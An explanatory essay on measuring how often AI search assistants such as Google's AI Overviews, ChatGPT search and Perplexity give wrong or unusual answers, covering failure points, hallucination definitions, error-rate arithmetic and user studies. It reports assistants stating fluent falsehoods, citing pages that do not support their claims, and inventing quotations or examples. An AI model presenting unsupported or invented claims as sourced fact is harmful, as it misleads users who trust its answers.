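# How often AI search assistants give unusual answers in everyday use, and how to measure it

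## AI search assistants and what counts as an unusual answer

An AI search assistant is a product that retrieves web pages for a query and has a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) write an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some of its search results, reach the most people. Google also runs AI Mode, a conversational version of search. OpenAI's ChatGPT can search the web in the middle of a chat, and Perplexity works in much the same way. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite a company figure of more than two billion AI Overview users. AI Mode passed a billion monthly users about a year after its American launch, according to Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*

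AI search assistants sometimes give strange or false answers. How often an ordinary user gets one is hard to establish, because people mean different things by a strange answer and each answer is produced in several steps, any of which can go wrong.

### One query, step by step

Suppose someone types "is the Millbrook pool open on Labor Day" (an invented pool). The system must first decide whether to search, since a language model can answer many questions from what it retained in training. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes automatic searches for questions that would benefit from current information, and users can also start a search manually. If the model doesn't search here, it answers from memory, perhaps with the pool's hours from three years ago. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) found that four commercial models occasionally did this on questions whose answers had changed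 since their training.

AI Overviews involve a different choice. The ordinary search runs anyway, and Google's software determines whether to show a summary above the results, so a failure at this step can be a summary that should not have appeared. Google's *AI features and your website* tells site owners that the summaries often do not appear, and Xu and colleagues point out that the company does not publish the criteria for showing them.

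Next the model writes search queries, which rarely use the user's exact words. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after getting the results, send a narrower query about one drug and a conference. The model can also use saved memories and a location guessed from the user's IP address, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may trigger a search for vegan ones. In its guide to generative AI features for website owners, Google describes "query fan-out", in which the model issues several related queries at once. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. For the pool question, the system might search for the wrong Millbrook, since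 a VPN can make a user appear to be in another state, or it might drop "Labor Day" and retrieve the normal Monday hours.

A search engine then picks and orders pages from its index, the stored record of pages it has visited. AI Overviews and AI Mode rely on Google's ordinary ranking systems, but Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains AI Overviews cited were absent from the first page of results for the same query. Last summer's schedule may rank above this year's notice. The notice may also be missing from the index, because Google can take from several days to several months to revisit a page.

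The model does not necessarily read the retrieved pages in full. Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google, discussed AI in search on the company's podcast *Search Off the Record* (Google, 2026). In Search Engine Journal's transcript, he describes AI Overviews as summaries of selected results that draw on titles, snippets (the short extracts under search results) and whatever further context the system can get from the pages. If a snippet includes the opening hours "Mondays 8 to 6" but not the line about public holidays further down the page, the snippet alone will be misleading.

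When the model then writes the answer, it can merge the indoor pool's hours with the outdoor pool's closing date, drop a qualifier, or fill a gap from memory. The answer reads smoothly with or without these errors. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such failures silent because the model produces a fluent wrong output when it might have declined to answer.

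Last, the system attaches citations, which can be wrong whether or not the text is. The link might lead to the town's home page, which has nothing about the holiday. A link beside a sentence also does not prove that the sentence came from that page. Google says its models search for more supporting pages while generating the response. OpenAI warns users that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open the source.

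An error at any of these steps could have produced the false answer "Yes, the pool is open from 8 to 6," and the user can't easily tell which step failed. Kale sorted failed searches into badly formed queries, poor sources and misused evidence. Most had gone wrong before the assistant began writing, so a strange answer is weak evidence that the user asked a strange question.

### Out of which distribution?

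Machine-learning researchers call data "out of distribution" when it is unlike the data a system was built on. A distribution assigns a probability to every item that might turn up, and p(x) is the probability of meeting input x in some body of data. Wang and colleagues count x as out of distribution when it is unlikely under that data, for example when p(x) falls below a chosen threshold τ. Because queries range gradually from familiar to unfamiliar, the percentage that researchers report as out of distribution depends on the threshold they choose.

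The idea also applies to whole datasets. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews several hundred papers on how language systems handle new data, and classifies the ways in which test data can differ from training data. Let x be an input and y its correct output. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between an input and its correct output, p(y|x), stays the same. In a label shift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. In a full shift, both change. For a search assistant, a covariate shift happens when people start phrasing their questions about the pool in new ways, and a label shift happens when the pool changes its hours, so the same question has a new answer.

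Calling an answer unusual means little without specifying the distribution it is being compared with. For an AI search assistant, that distribution could be at least three things: the model's training data, the queries the company used to tune and test the product, or the assistant's own usual answers.

Training data is the textbook reference for what counts as unusual, but it is the least usable one for commercial models. Training happens in stages, and Wang and colleagues note that an input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. Their example is a coding instruction in an odd format. The model may have seen plenty of similar text in pretraining, the long first stage on general text, but nothing like it in the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions. If it then fails, it has had too little training on the format, and more knowledge would not help. Checking any of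 this requires a representative sample of each stage's data, but outsiders often have only summary statistics, or nothing, for proprietary models.

Researchers have found ways around the problem, but none transfers well to a commercial search product. One is to train a small model on data they know completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, and then feeding it text with typos, which were new to the model. Another is to measure overlap with the training data where that data is open. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images, reports an overlap of at most 5% between one of its image sets and the training data, for at least 90% of open-source models. Nobody outside the company can run that check on a closed model. The most common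 approach is to assume that the test data differs from the training data. Hupkes and colleagues call this an "assumed shift" and found many examples, some of them from researchers who had no access to the training data.

The queries used for tuning and testing are a more sensible reference for a search product, since they show what its makers prepared it for. In remarks transcribed by Search Engine Journal, Todorovic gives some idea of how Google uses them. Engineers build an experimental version of search, draw random user queries on which it differs from the current version, and have human raters compare the two sets of results under published guidelines. Thousands of changes go through this process each year, including changes to AI features. Google doesn't publish the queries, so outsiders can only guess whether a given query is unusual compared with them.

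Users also keep changing what they ask. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* quotes John Mueller of Google as saying that about 15% of each day's queries are new to the company, a long-standing figure that AI search has not changed. That 15% includes queries much like earlier ones. For example, "Millbrook pool open Labor Day 2026" may be a string nobody has typed before, but it closely resembles thousands of others. A better sign of change is Mohan's figure that the average AI Mode search is three times as long as a traditional one. A test set of short keyword queries would represent that traffic poorly.

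That leaves the assistant's own usual answers, which outsiders can observe. Anyone can ask the same question fifty times and see which reply differs from the rest, or collect answers to many questions and look for a kind that rarely occurs. But what counts as usual depends on the user and the date. Location and saved memories alter the searches, as described above, and companies change the software without saying much about it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, relays figures from Promptwatch, a firm that tracks chatbot responses. For weeks, fewer than 1 in 200 of the ChatGPT searches it tracked used the "site:" operator, which restricts a search to one website. On August 8, 2026, the share rose to 16 or 17%. In an announcement two days earlier, OpenAI had promised paying users more reliable facts and more focused answers. The figures cover only prompts that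 Promptwatch tracks, but they suggest that answers collected in July came from a system that searched differently from the one people used in late August.

Even if a company froze its software, the web would keep changing. New pages appear, old ones go stale, and the index lags behind both. Site owners can also withdraw material. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announces a test of a switch that keeps a site out of AI answers without affecting its ordinary ranking. If the town of Millbrook used that switch, the AI answer would lose the best source on the town's pool. Kale released dated snapshots of the test questions for similar reasons, and conceded that searches of the live web cannot be repeated exactly.

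### Unfamiliar, unusual, wrong, unsupported

A reference distribution makes it possible to separate four descriptions that people often confuse, though none implies another. An unfamiliar query is unlike those the company used to train, tune or test the system. An unusual answer is of a kind that the assistant rarely gives and a competent user would not expect. A wrong answer states something false about what the user asked. An unsupported claim is a statement in an answer that the cited pages do not back up.

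An unfamiliar query can get a good answer. For example, very few people have probably asked, "Will a cuckoo clock keep time on a houseboat?" The assistant replies that rocking disturbs the pendulum, so the clock will run badly or stop, and links to a page on pendulum clocks that explains why.

An assistant can give an unusual answer to an ordinary query. Suppose a user asks "how many ounces are in a pound", probably one of the most familiar queries, and the assistant answers "12" because it drew on a jeweler's page about troy weight, the system for precious metals. That answer is wrong for nearly everyone who asks.

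Unusualness is a poor test for falsehood. An assistant might give someone in Ohio the correct boiling point of water at sea level, but in Portuguese, when the question was in English. It might also say "Yes, the pool is open from 8 to 6" when the pool is closed. False answers like this one, which look like all the others, are the most likely to mislead.

A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. Suppose the pool answer adds that the pool opened in 1962 and cites the page with the opening hours, which doesn't give that date. The claim is unsupported, even though the town archive confirms it. A page that nobody has updated since last summer may also fully support the false opening hours.

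That last case is central to a dispute over the word "hallucination". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word's history. In machine translation research it first meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Later usage widened to cover any fluent statement that is factually wrong. The 1962 claim is a hallucination only in the summarization sense, and the stale opening hours are one only in the broad factual sense.

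Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to judge online sources, calls the term "hallucination" "nearly worthless" now that people use it for every error. He would reserve it for things a model makes up out of nothing. *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate it?* (Willison, 2025) discusses his example of misinformation about a photograph. AI Mode usually handled it correctly but sometimes repeated it as fact, and the incorrect answers faithfully summarized web pages that were themselves wrong.

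Liu and colleagues would keep the word "hallucination" but require evaluators to specify what counts as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. A faithful summary of a false page therefore counts as a hallucination if the standard is the real world, but not if it is the retrieved pages. They also exclude some failures from the definition, such as a poor plan based on correct beliefs.

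Caulfield's distinction between invention and bad sourcing matters much more to engineers, who have to fix the two differently, than to a user who got a wrong answer. For counting, "wrong answer" and "unsupported claim" are safer terms because each makes clear what the checker has to compare the answer with.

### What a rate counts

An error rate is the number of items with a stated fault divided by the number of items in a stated set. Both numbers need to be reported, and the choice of what to count as an item can change the rate enormously.

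In a hypothetical week, ten people each have five conversations with an assistant. Each conversation contains four answers, and each answer makes ten factual claims. A careful checker finds 12 false claims among the 2,000. Some answers contain two false claims, some conversations contain two answers with errors, and some people have two conversations with errors.

| Unit | With at least one false claim | Total | Rate |
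|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 12 | 2,000 | 0.6% |
| Answer | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| Conversation | 6 | 50 | 12% |
| User per week | 4 | 10 | 40% |

All four rates are correct and describe the same week. A company could truthfully advertise that 99.4% of claims were accurate, and a newspaper could truthfully report that two users in five got false information.

The percentage of answers that are wrong does not determine how many people get a wrong answer. If each answer had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer among a user's 20 would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. In the example, only 40% of users got a wrong answer, because the errors were concentrated among people who got several. Real errors may cluster too, since someone who asks about one obscure subject tends to ask about it again.

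Assistants that write longer answers will also tend to have a worse rate per answer under the rule that Liu and colleagues propose, because a single false claim fails the whole answer. This happens even if each claim is as reliable as before. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting AI Overviews into single factual statements and counting those. But then somebody has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and a trivial mistake about the pool's founding date counts as much as the one that led a family to go there on a holiday.

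The measured error rate can depend heavily on how the checker counts claims that nobody can check. Suppose the checker finds 12 of 2,000 claims false and cannot settle another 200. Counting the 200 as correct gives an error rate of 0.6%, leaving them out gives 0.7%, and counting them as errors gives 10.6%.

The stated set also has to match the queries the rate is meant to describe, known as the query population. For AI Overviews, this includes deciding whether to count searches that produce no overview. If overviews appear on a quarter of searches and 4% of overviews are wrong, then 1% of all searches produce a wrong overview. The 4% rate is useful for judging how far to trust an overview, and the 1% rate for estimating how often Google users see a wrong one.

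## What one user's own error rate can and cannot show

People often judge an AI search assistant from their own experience: "I use it daily and it has been odd three times this year." If daily use came to about 300 answers, that is a rate of 3 in 300, or 1%. This rate gives some information, but less than it seems to, because both numbers come from memory, "odd" means whatever struck the user at the time, and the questions all come from one person.

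### A published comparison

Elizabeth (2024), a blogger, compared several assistants in *Perplexity wins my AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong. After using Perplexity for work for three to four weeks, Elizabeth had never caught it hallucinating on a factual question. When real answers were scarce, it sometimes drew tenuous connections instead of reporting that it had found nothing, but Elizabeth didn't count those answers as hallucinations. The post doesn't give the number of questions Elizabeth asked during those weeks.

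Elizabeth then put a few questions to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Google. One was about the link between fractals and chaos theory. Another, prompted by a sick kitten, was how long the bacterium Bordetella stays contagious after antibiotic treatment begins. Perplexity suggested 5 to 10 days, which matched the source it cited. ChatGPT suggested 24 to 48 hours, which Elizabeth called dangerous because it contradicted the only source checked. Elizabeth hadn't verified Perplexity's figure anywhere else, so the judgment about which answer was right rested on a single source.

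Commenters disputed the verdict. One had used Perplexity twice since hearing Elizabeth mention it, and both times found a claim that was missing from the document cited for it. Elizabeth replied that a first hallucination had appeared shortly after the post.

A second reader found Perplexity superficial and preferred Claude. This reader said they had asked both for single-player games that keep some of their logic on company servers. Perplexity found no examples and Claude listed six. The reader cited this as evidence in Claude's favor until, partway through the discussion, they checked two of the six, No Man's Sky and Spore, and decided that Claude's claim was almost certainly false.

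Elizabeth also asked Perplexity this reader's question about intellectual disabilities in childhood and got the same poor answer, then got a better one by rewording the question. Elizabeth guessed that the two wanted different things. Elizabeth mostly wanted a search engine, and perhaps phrased questions in a way that suited Perplexity.

One person had seen no failures in several weeks, and another had seen two in two tries with the same product. Both could be right, because Elizabeth was counting wrong answers, the first reader was counting unsupported claims, and they were asking different questions.

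### The arithmetic of small counts

Suppose for now that a user notices every odd answer and counts correctly, and that each answer has the same chance p of being odd, independently of the rest. The chance of exactly k odd answers among n is then

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. An exact 95% interval contains the values of p that fit the observed count tolerably well. For three in 300, the lower limit is the p at which three or more odd answers would turn up only 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.2%. The upper limit is the p at which three or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time, about 2.9%. The same tally therefore fits an assistant that is odd once in 480 answers and one that is odd once in 35. The usual shortcut, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, breaks down with counts this small. Here it gives a range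 from −0.1% to 2.1%, and no rate can be negative.

A user who has seen nothing odd in 300 answers can't conclude that the rate is zero. The chance of a clean run of n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean answers the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%, and after 30 it is 10%. The rule puts the whole 5% on one side, while the exact interval reserves 2.5% for each end, so its upper limit after 300 clean answers is slightly higher, at 1.2%.

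A sample of 300 answers only weakly distinguishes a good assistant from a mediocre one, which is clearer if we start from a known error rate and work out what users would see.

| True rate of odd answers | Users who see none in 300 | Users who see one or two | Users who see three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 99% |

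A user who has seen three odd answers can rule out a rate of 0.1% but not 0.3%. A user who has seen none can be fairly sure the rate is below 3%.

Elizabeth first reported no hallucinations in several weeks, then one soon after. Both reports are consistent with Perplexity not having changed between the post and the reply. Suppose Elizabeth had asked 250 questions, which is a guess. An assistant that fails on average once in 250 answers would still have a 37% chance of answering all 250 without a failure, and it could then fail at any time.

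### Who posts

The interval is valid for a user chosen before anyone knows the result, but users who post their error rates on forums choose themselves, often because of the result.

If 10,000 people each get 300 answers from an assistant whose true rate of odd answers is 1 in 1,000, about 7,400 of them will see no odd answers. About 36 will see three or more by chance, and they are the most likely to post about it. Each of them can truthfully report a rate of at least 1%, ten times the true rate. An exact confidence interval wouldn't correct this, because the interval for three odd answers in 300 starts at 0.2%, above the true rate of 0.1%. The method still works as intended, since the intervals for the other 9,964 or so users all contain the true rate. But a reader who sees only the 36 posts will think the assistant is far worse than it is.

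Selection can also favor a product. A reviewer who has just had an excellent month is inclined to recommend it, and Elizabeth half-joked that she might jinx things by writing so soon. The count also depends on when the user stops to write, since someone who writes during a clean run reports zero errors and someone who writes after a bad answer reports at least one. Some people may start counting because of a failure and then include it, which guarantees a rate above zero.

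Pooling all users' counts would solve the problem. Together, the 10,000 users would have about 3,000 odd answers in 3 million, which is the true rate. But the pool has to include counts from users who saw no odd answers.

### How many wrong answers people notice

The arithmetic so far assumes that the user notices every error. Missed errors always lower the tally. If the true error rate is p and the user notices a fraction d of the errors (the detection probability), the tally estimates d × p. For a user who notices one error in five and records a 1% error rate, the estimated true rate is 5%. Both ends of the interval are also multiplied by five, which changes it from 0.2–2.9% to about 1–14.5%. The upper limit after 300 answers with no noticed errors rises from 1% to 5%.

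Little is known about how large d is in ordinary searching. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people deal with false AI output. It separates skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. A user can suspect an answer and follow it anyway, or reject one without having found any particular error, so nearly all the available numbers are only indirect evidence of how often users notice errors.

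The closest figure to "one in five" comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants were given reasoning puzzles and an AI chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Across 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to the Ars Technica report *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

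Even 19.7% may overstate how often people notice errors, because some people overrule a chatbot whatever it tells them. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw gives figures from the first experiment, where using the chat was optional. Participants who opened it followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time, so they rejected up to 10% of the correct advice and roughly 20% of the incorrect advice. If the rejections of correct advice reflect general distrust, the errors themselves account for only about half of the rejections of incorrect advice.

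In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain, and let them search freely. Some got an ordinary results page. Others also got an AI summary that the researchers had built in the style of an AI Overview. A hidden instruction made the summary wrong whenever someone searched for the answer directly. Of the people with ordinary results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those with the false summary. Confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 5.33 and 5.27 on a seven-point scale, so the people who had been misled gave little sign of knowing it.

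The experiment is good evidence that a false summary leads many people to the wrong answer, but it doesn't show how many of the 43.2% who answered correctly noticed the error. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing at random would have got about half of them right, and some participants may already have held the correct belief. Accuracy also varied greatly by topic, with 89.4% of participants across all the groups right about melatonin and jet lag, against 32.6% about traction.

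Checking is easier to observe than noticing. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Half of the answers were wrong. There was a web search button below, and a browser extension recorded which sites participants visited. Eighty-two people consulted pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. Their general trust in chatbots predicted checking, as did, to a lesser extent, whether they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

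Two people who get identical answers from the same assistant could report very different error rates because one habitually checks the answers. Checking doesn't reliably catch errors either, since visits to non-AI pages did not predict accuracy in the experiment. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could easily turn up the same mistake. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who felt more familiar with the subject were more likely to agree with it.

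People also seem bad at learning from experience when nobody tells them the right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions from fields such as physics and probability with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-right assistant 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

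Most searches don't come with that kind of feedback, but users sometimes discover an error when they act on an answer. A family told that the Millbrook pool is open on Labor Day will notice the mistake when they find the gate locked, but someone who reads that a supplement improves fertility may never find out if the claim is wrong. The chance of noticing an error therefore depends on the subject, and a user's own tally will consist mostly of errors that become obvious without checking.

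People often check an answer because they doubt it, and AI advice appears to reduce that doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses. Without rewards for accuracy, people with the advice answered more questions than a group without it, got fewer right, and felt more confident. Paying people for accuracy restored some of their doubt, but they still doubted less than people without AI. By the same reasoning, users probably catch more errors in searches that matter to them.

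Skilled professionals can have this problem too. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality. It also reports that a journalist who covered AI lost a job after publishing quotations that AI had made up.

People often become suspicious of an answer because it looks strange. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), slightly less than half of students' comments described recognizing a hallucination because the answer seemed inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of American adults. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 11% mentioned checking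 when a result looked suspicious or absurd or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check for these reasons may not do so when errors are hard to spot. Citations can also reduce suspicion even when nobody reads them. A researcher told the Columbia Journalism Review that participants in one study trusted an answer because it cited CNN, often without clicking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users clicked on references at most about 12% of the time.

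A count of "odd" answers is therefore a fair record of unusual answers, at least in subjects the user knows, but a poor record of wrong ones. A user who lacks the relevant background, such as someone who doesn't know how many ounces are in a pound, can fail to notice that an answer is unusual.

One in five is a reasonable value of d to calculate with, though one in two or one in ten would also be defensible for some kinds of question. These experiments used errors that researchers had picked or planted, and ordinary errors could be easier or harder to catch. Users also raise false alarms, which increase the tally. Some participants studied by Yazan and colleagues rejected correct answers because they assumed the question was too hard for the chatbot. A formal study has to correct for both missed errors and false alarms.

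### Which answers enter the count

Even a user who noticed every error would be measuring the error rate only on their own questions. A commenter on the 2024 blog post *LLM error rates* estimated the error rate of their own AI-assisted work at about 1%, without counting any answers. They started from an assumed 20%, halved it for using reliable sources, cut it by 40% for having models check one another, took off a little more for tidier inputs, and cut the remainder by 80% for human editing. The commenter also quoted some published rates. In reply to those, the blogger objected to treating hallucination as a flat rate at all, and asked what a rate for human error would mean without a context.

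The point about context can be written as a weighted average. If a user asks several kinds of question, the overall error rate is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each w is the share of questions of one kind and each r is the error rate on that kind. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 0.5% of recipe questions and 5% of questions about local events. A keen cook whose questions are 90% recipes has a rate of 0.95%. A neighbor who asks about recipes only 10% of the time has a rate of 4.55%. A narrow mix can therefore push a personal rate either way relative to the public's, and the direction is unknown until somebody finds out what the public asks.

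The mix of questions also changes as users learn what the assistant gets wrong. After a few bad answers, the neighbor stops asking about events and calls the town hall instead, and the error rate falls to 0.5% even though the assistant hasn't changed. In the LessWrong discussion, the second reader already took requests for examples to Claude because Perplexity was bad at them. This is sensible, but it lowers the tally over time and hides the faults the user knows best.

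Follow-up questions create a different difficulty. If the assistant picks the wrong Millbrook in its first answer, the next four answers about parking, prices, lessons and lockers will probably be wrong too. This needn't move the average in either direction, but it makes the interval too narrow, since five answers that stand or fall together provide little more information than one. The standard correction replaces the number of answers n with an effective sample size:

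n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of answers in each conversation, and ρ measures how strongly errors within a conversation are correlated, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if the answers are always all right or all wrong. With 300 answers in conversations of five and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 3 and the effective sample size is 100. If none of the 300 answers were odd, the upper limit on the error rate would then be 3% instead of 1%. If all three odd answers came from a single conversation, it is more honest to report one bad conversation in 60, for which the exact interval is 0.04% to 8.9%.

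Memory distorts both the number of errors a user reports and the total number of answers they compare it with. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people judged a model less accurate after it failed on an easy task than after it failed on a hard one. People probably also remember an absurd answer to a simple question longer than a slightly wrong date. Forgetting errors lowers the count, but a vivid failure can make someone feel that it happens "all the time." Hardly anybody remembers the uneventful answers, so the total is usually a guess, and guessing too low inflates the error rate. Users may not know how many AI Overviews they have seen. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% of participants misreported whether the results page in front of them had included an AI summary.

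Finally, the assistant changes while the user is counting its errors. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct AI Overviews on one set of test questions rose from 85% to 91% after Google moved to a newer model. A user whose year was split evenly between versions with error rates of 15% and 9% would record 12%, which is not the rate of either version. A full-year tally overstates the current error rate if the assistant has improved and understates it if the assistant has got worse. Examples of bad answers also go out of date quickly. Yazan and colleagues had planned to reuse questions that two competing assistants had both answered badly, according to human raters, but found that current models answered most of them correctly.

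Users can also change how carefully they check answers. One respondent quoted by Kelley and colleagues used to check AI results but had become more trusting after long use. A user who notices a smaller share of errors will record fewer of them even if the assistant makes as many as before, so a falling personal tally doesn't show that the error rate has fallen.

### What a tally does establish

A single saved example proves that a fault exists. The LessWrong reader who found two citations that didn't support their claims showed that Perplexity can make this error, however many of its other answers are good. Such an example is useful to engineers and to anyone who has heard that the product never does this.

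The count also gives a rough upper limit on how often this user will notice a failure, provided that the questions and the product stay much the same. Someone who has noticed 3 failures in 300 answers can expect to notice fewer than about 3 in 100 in future. That may be enough to decide whether the assistant is too annoying to use, but unnoticed errors matter far more when deciding whether to trust it about a drug dose.

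A user who has kept their queries can use a tally to detect a large change after an update. If the odd answers came from separate conversations, an increase from one in the 150 answers before an update to twelve in the 150 after it would be hard to explain by chance. Most real changes are smaller. With 150 answers on each side, a fall in the error rate from 15% to 9% would produce about 22 errors before and 14 after, on average, and two batches from an unchanged assistant fairly often differ by that much. A user who catches only a fifth of the errors would see perhaps four before and three after.

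Asking the new version old questions is a better test, but repeating only the failures can make an update look like an improvement when it isn't. If an assistant gets a certain question wrong one time in four, a user who saves the question after a wrong answer and asks it again after the update has a 75% chance of a correct answer even if the update did nothing. To avoid this, the user needs to ask each saved question several times both before and after the update, and to include some that the assistant answered correctly the first time.

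### A log that improves the estimate

A simple log removes several of these problems. Before starting, the user writes down what will count as a fault, such as "the answer states something false about what I asked," and sets an end date. Deciding both in advance keeps the user from stretching the definition to fit a memorable answer or ending the count when the assistant looks especially good or bad. The user also leaves out the failure that prompted the log.

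The user then records every query, including the dull ones. Each entry should include the date, the exact wording, the product, whether the query was a follow-up, and a copy of the answer with its links, because both the answer and the linked pages may change by next week. For Google searches, the user also records whether an AI Overview appeared. The user flags the entry if anything looks wrong at the time.

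At the end of each week, the user checks all the flagged answers and a random tenth of the rest, which can be chosen with a ten-sided die. It is better to choose the sample after reading the answers, because people read more carefully if they know they will have to check an answer. The user should check against the best source available, such as the town's own notice or a phone call to the pool, because a quick web search may repeat the error. Some answers will remain unsettled and should be recorded in a separate column.

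Suppose that after 300 answers the user has flagged three, all of them wrong, and has checked 30 of the other 297. Two of those 30 turn out to be wrong. At that rate, the 297 unflagged answers contain about 20 errors (2/30 × 297), so the estimated total is 23 and the error rate is about 7.6%. The user noticed three of those 23, a detection probability of about 13%. Counting only the flagged answers would have given an error rate of 1%.

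These estimates are rough. The exact interval for two in 30 runs from 0.8% to 22%, which corresponds to between two and 65 unnoticed errors. The overall error rate could be from about 2% to 23%, and the detection probability from 4% to 55%. More checking narrows the range. A person who gets ten answers a day and checks one of them will have checked about 365 after a year. If all of those are correct, the rule of three puts the error rate among unflagged answers below about 0.8%.

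## Surveys of users and failures that made the news

Unlike forum posts, surveys include users who have seen nothing wrong. But their results depend on what people noticed and remember, and few pollsters ask about errors.

### What pollsters asked

Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, came closest to asking how often errors happen. In August 2025 it surveyed 5,153 US adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew asked those who get news from chatbots at least rarely, about a quarter of adults, how often they "come across news from AI chatbots" that they think is inaccurate (*American Trends Panel Wave 177*, 2025). About half of this group chose at least "sometimes", including 16% who chose "extremely often" or "often". Another 22% chose "rarely" or "never", and 29% weren't sure (Pew Research Center, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from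 AI chatbots like ChatGPT*).

Nobody can turn these answers into an error rate, because "sometimes" could mean one bad answer in ten or one in a thousand. The question also covers only news, and it records what people believe is inaccurate. A third of the same group generally found it difficult to tell what was true in chatbot news, and another 42% weren't sure whether they found it difficult or easy, so many of them were in a poor position to judge how much of it was wrong. Pew's published questions about AI summaries in search results cover how often people see them, how useful they find them and how much they trust them, but not errors.

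Companies with a commercial interest have asked users about errors more directly. In May 2025, the marketing agency NP Digital commissioned a survey of 1,000 US adults, and 25.3% said they had noticed "major errors" in AI Overviews in the year since its launch, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*. Half of the errors were inaccuracies, and about a fifth were irrelevant answers, which may have contained nothing false. In a survey by the chatbot developer ChatOn, 36% of respondents had encountered outdated information, 33% contradictions and 19% invented sources, according to BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources*. The polling firm YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reported that one in nine Britons who use AI daily to find facts said they had never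 encountered it hallucinating.

### From a share of people to a share of answers

All of these percentages count people rather than answers. A person can truthfully say "I have seen an error" after one bad answer, whether they have had ten answers or ten thousand. If errors are independent, the share of users who get at least one wrong answer in n answers is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an assistant gives one wrong answer in 200 and each user asks 100 questions. About 39% of users will receive at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). If users notice only one error in five, about 9.5% of all users will have an error to report in a survey.

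| Answers per user | Users who get a wrong answer, at 1 in 200 | Users who notice one, catching 1 in 5 | Noticed errors per answer if 25.3% of users report one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 1 in 35 |
| 100 | 39% | 9.5% | 1 in 340 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% | 1 in 3,400 |

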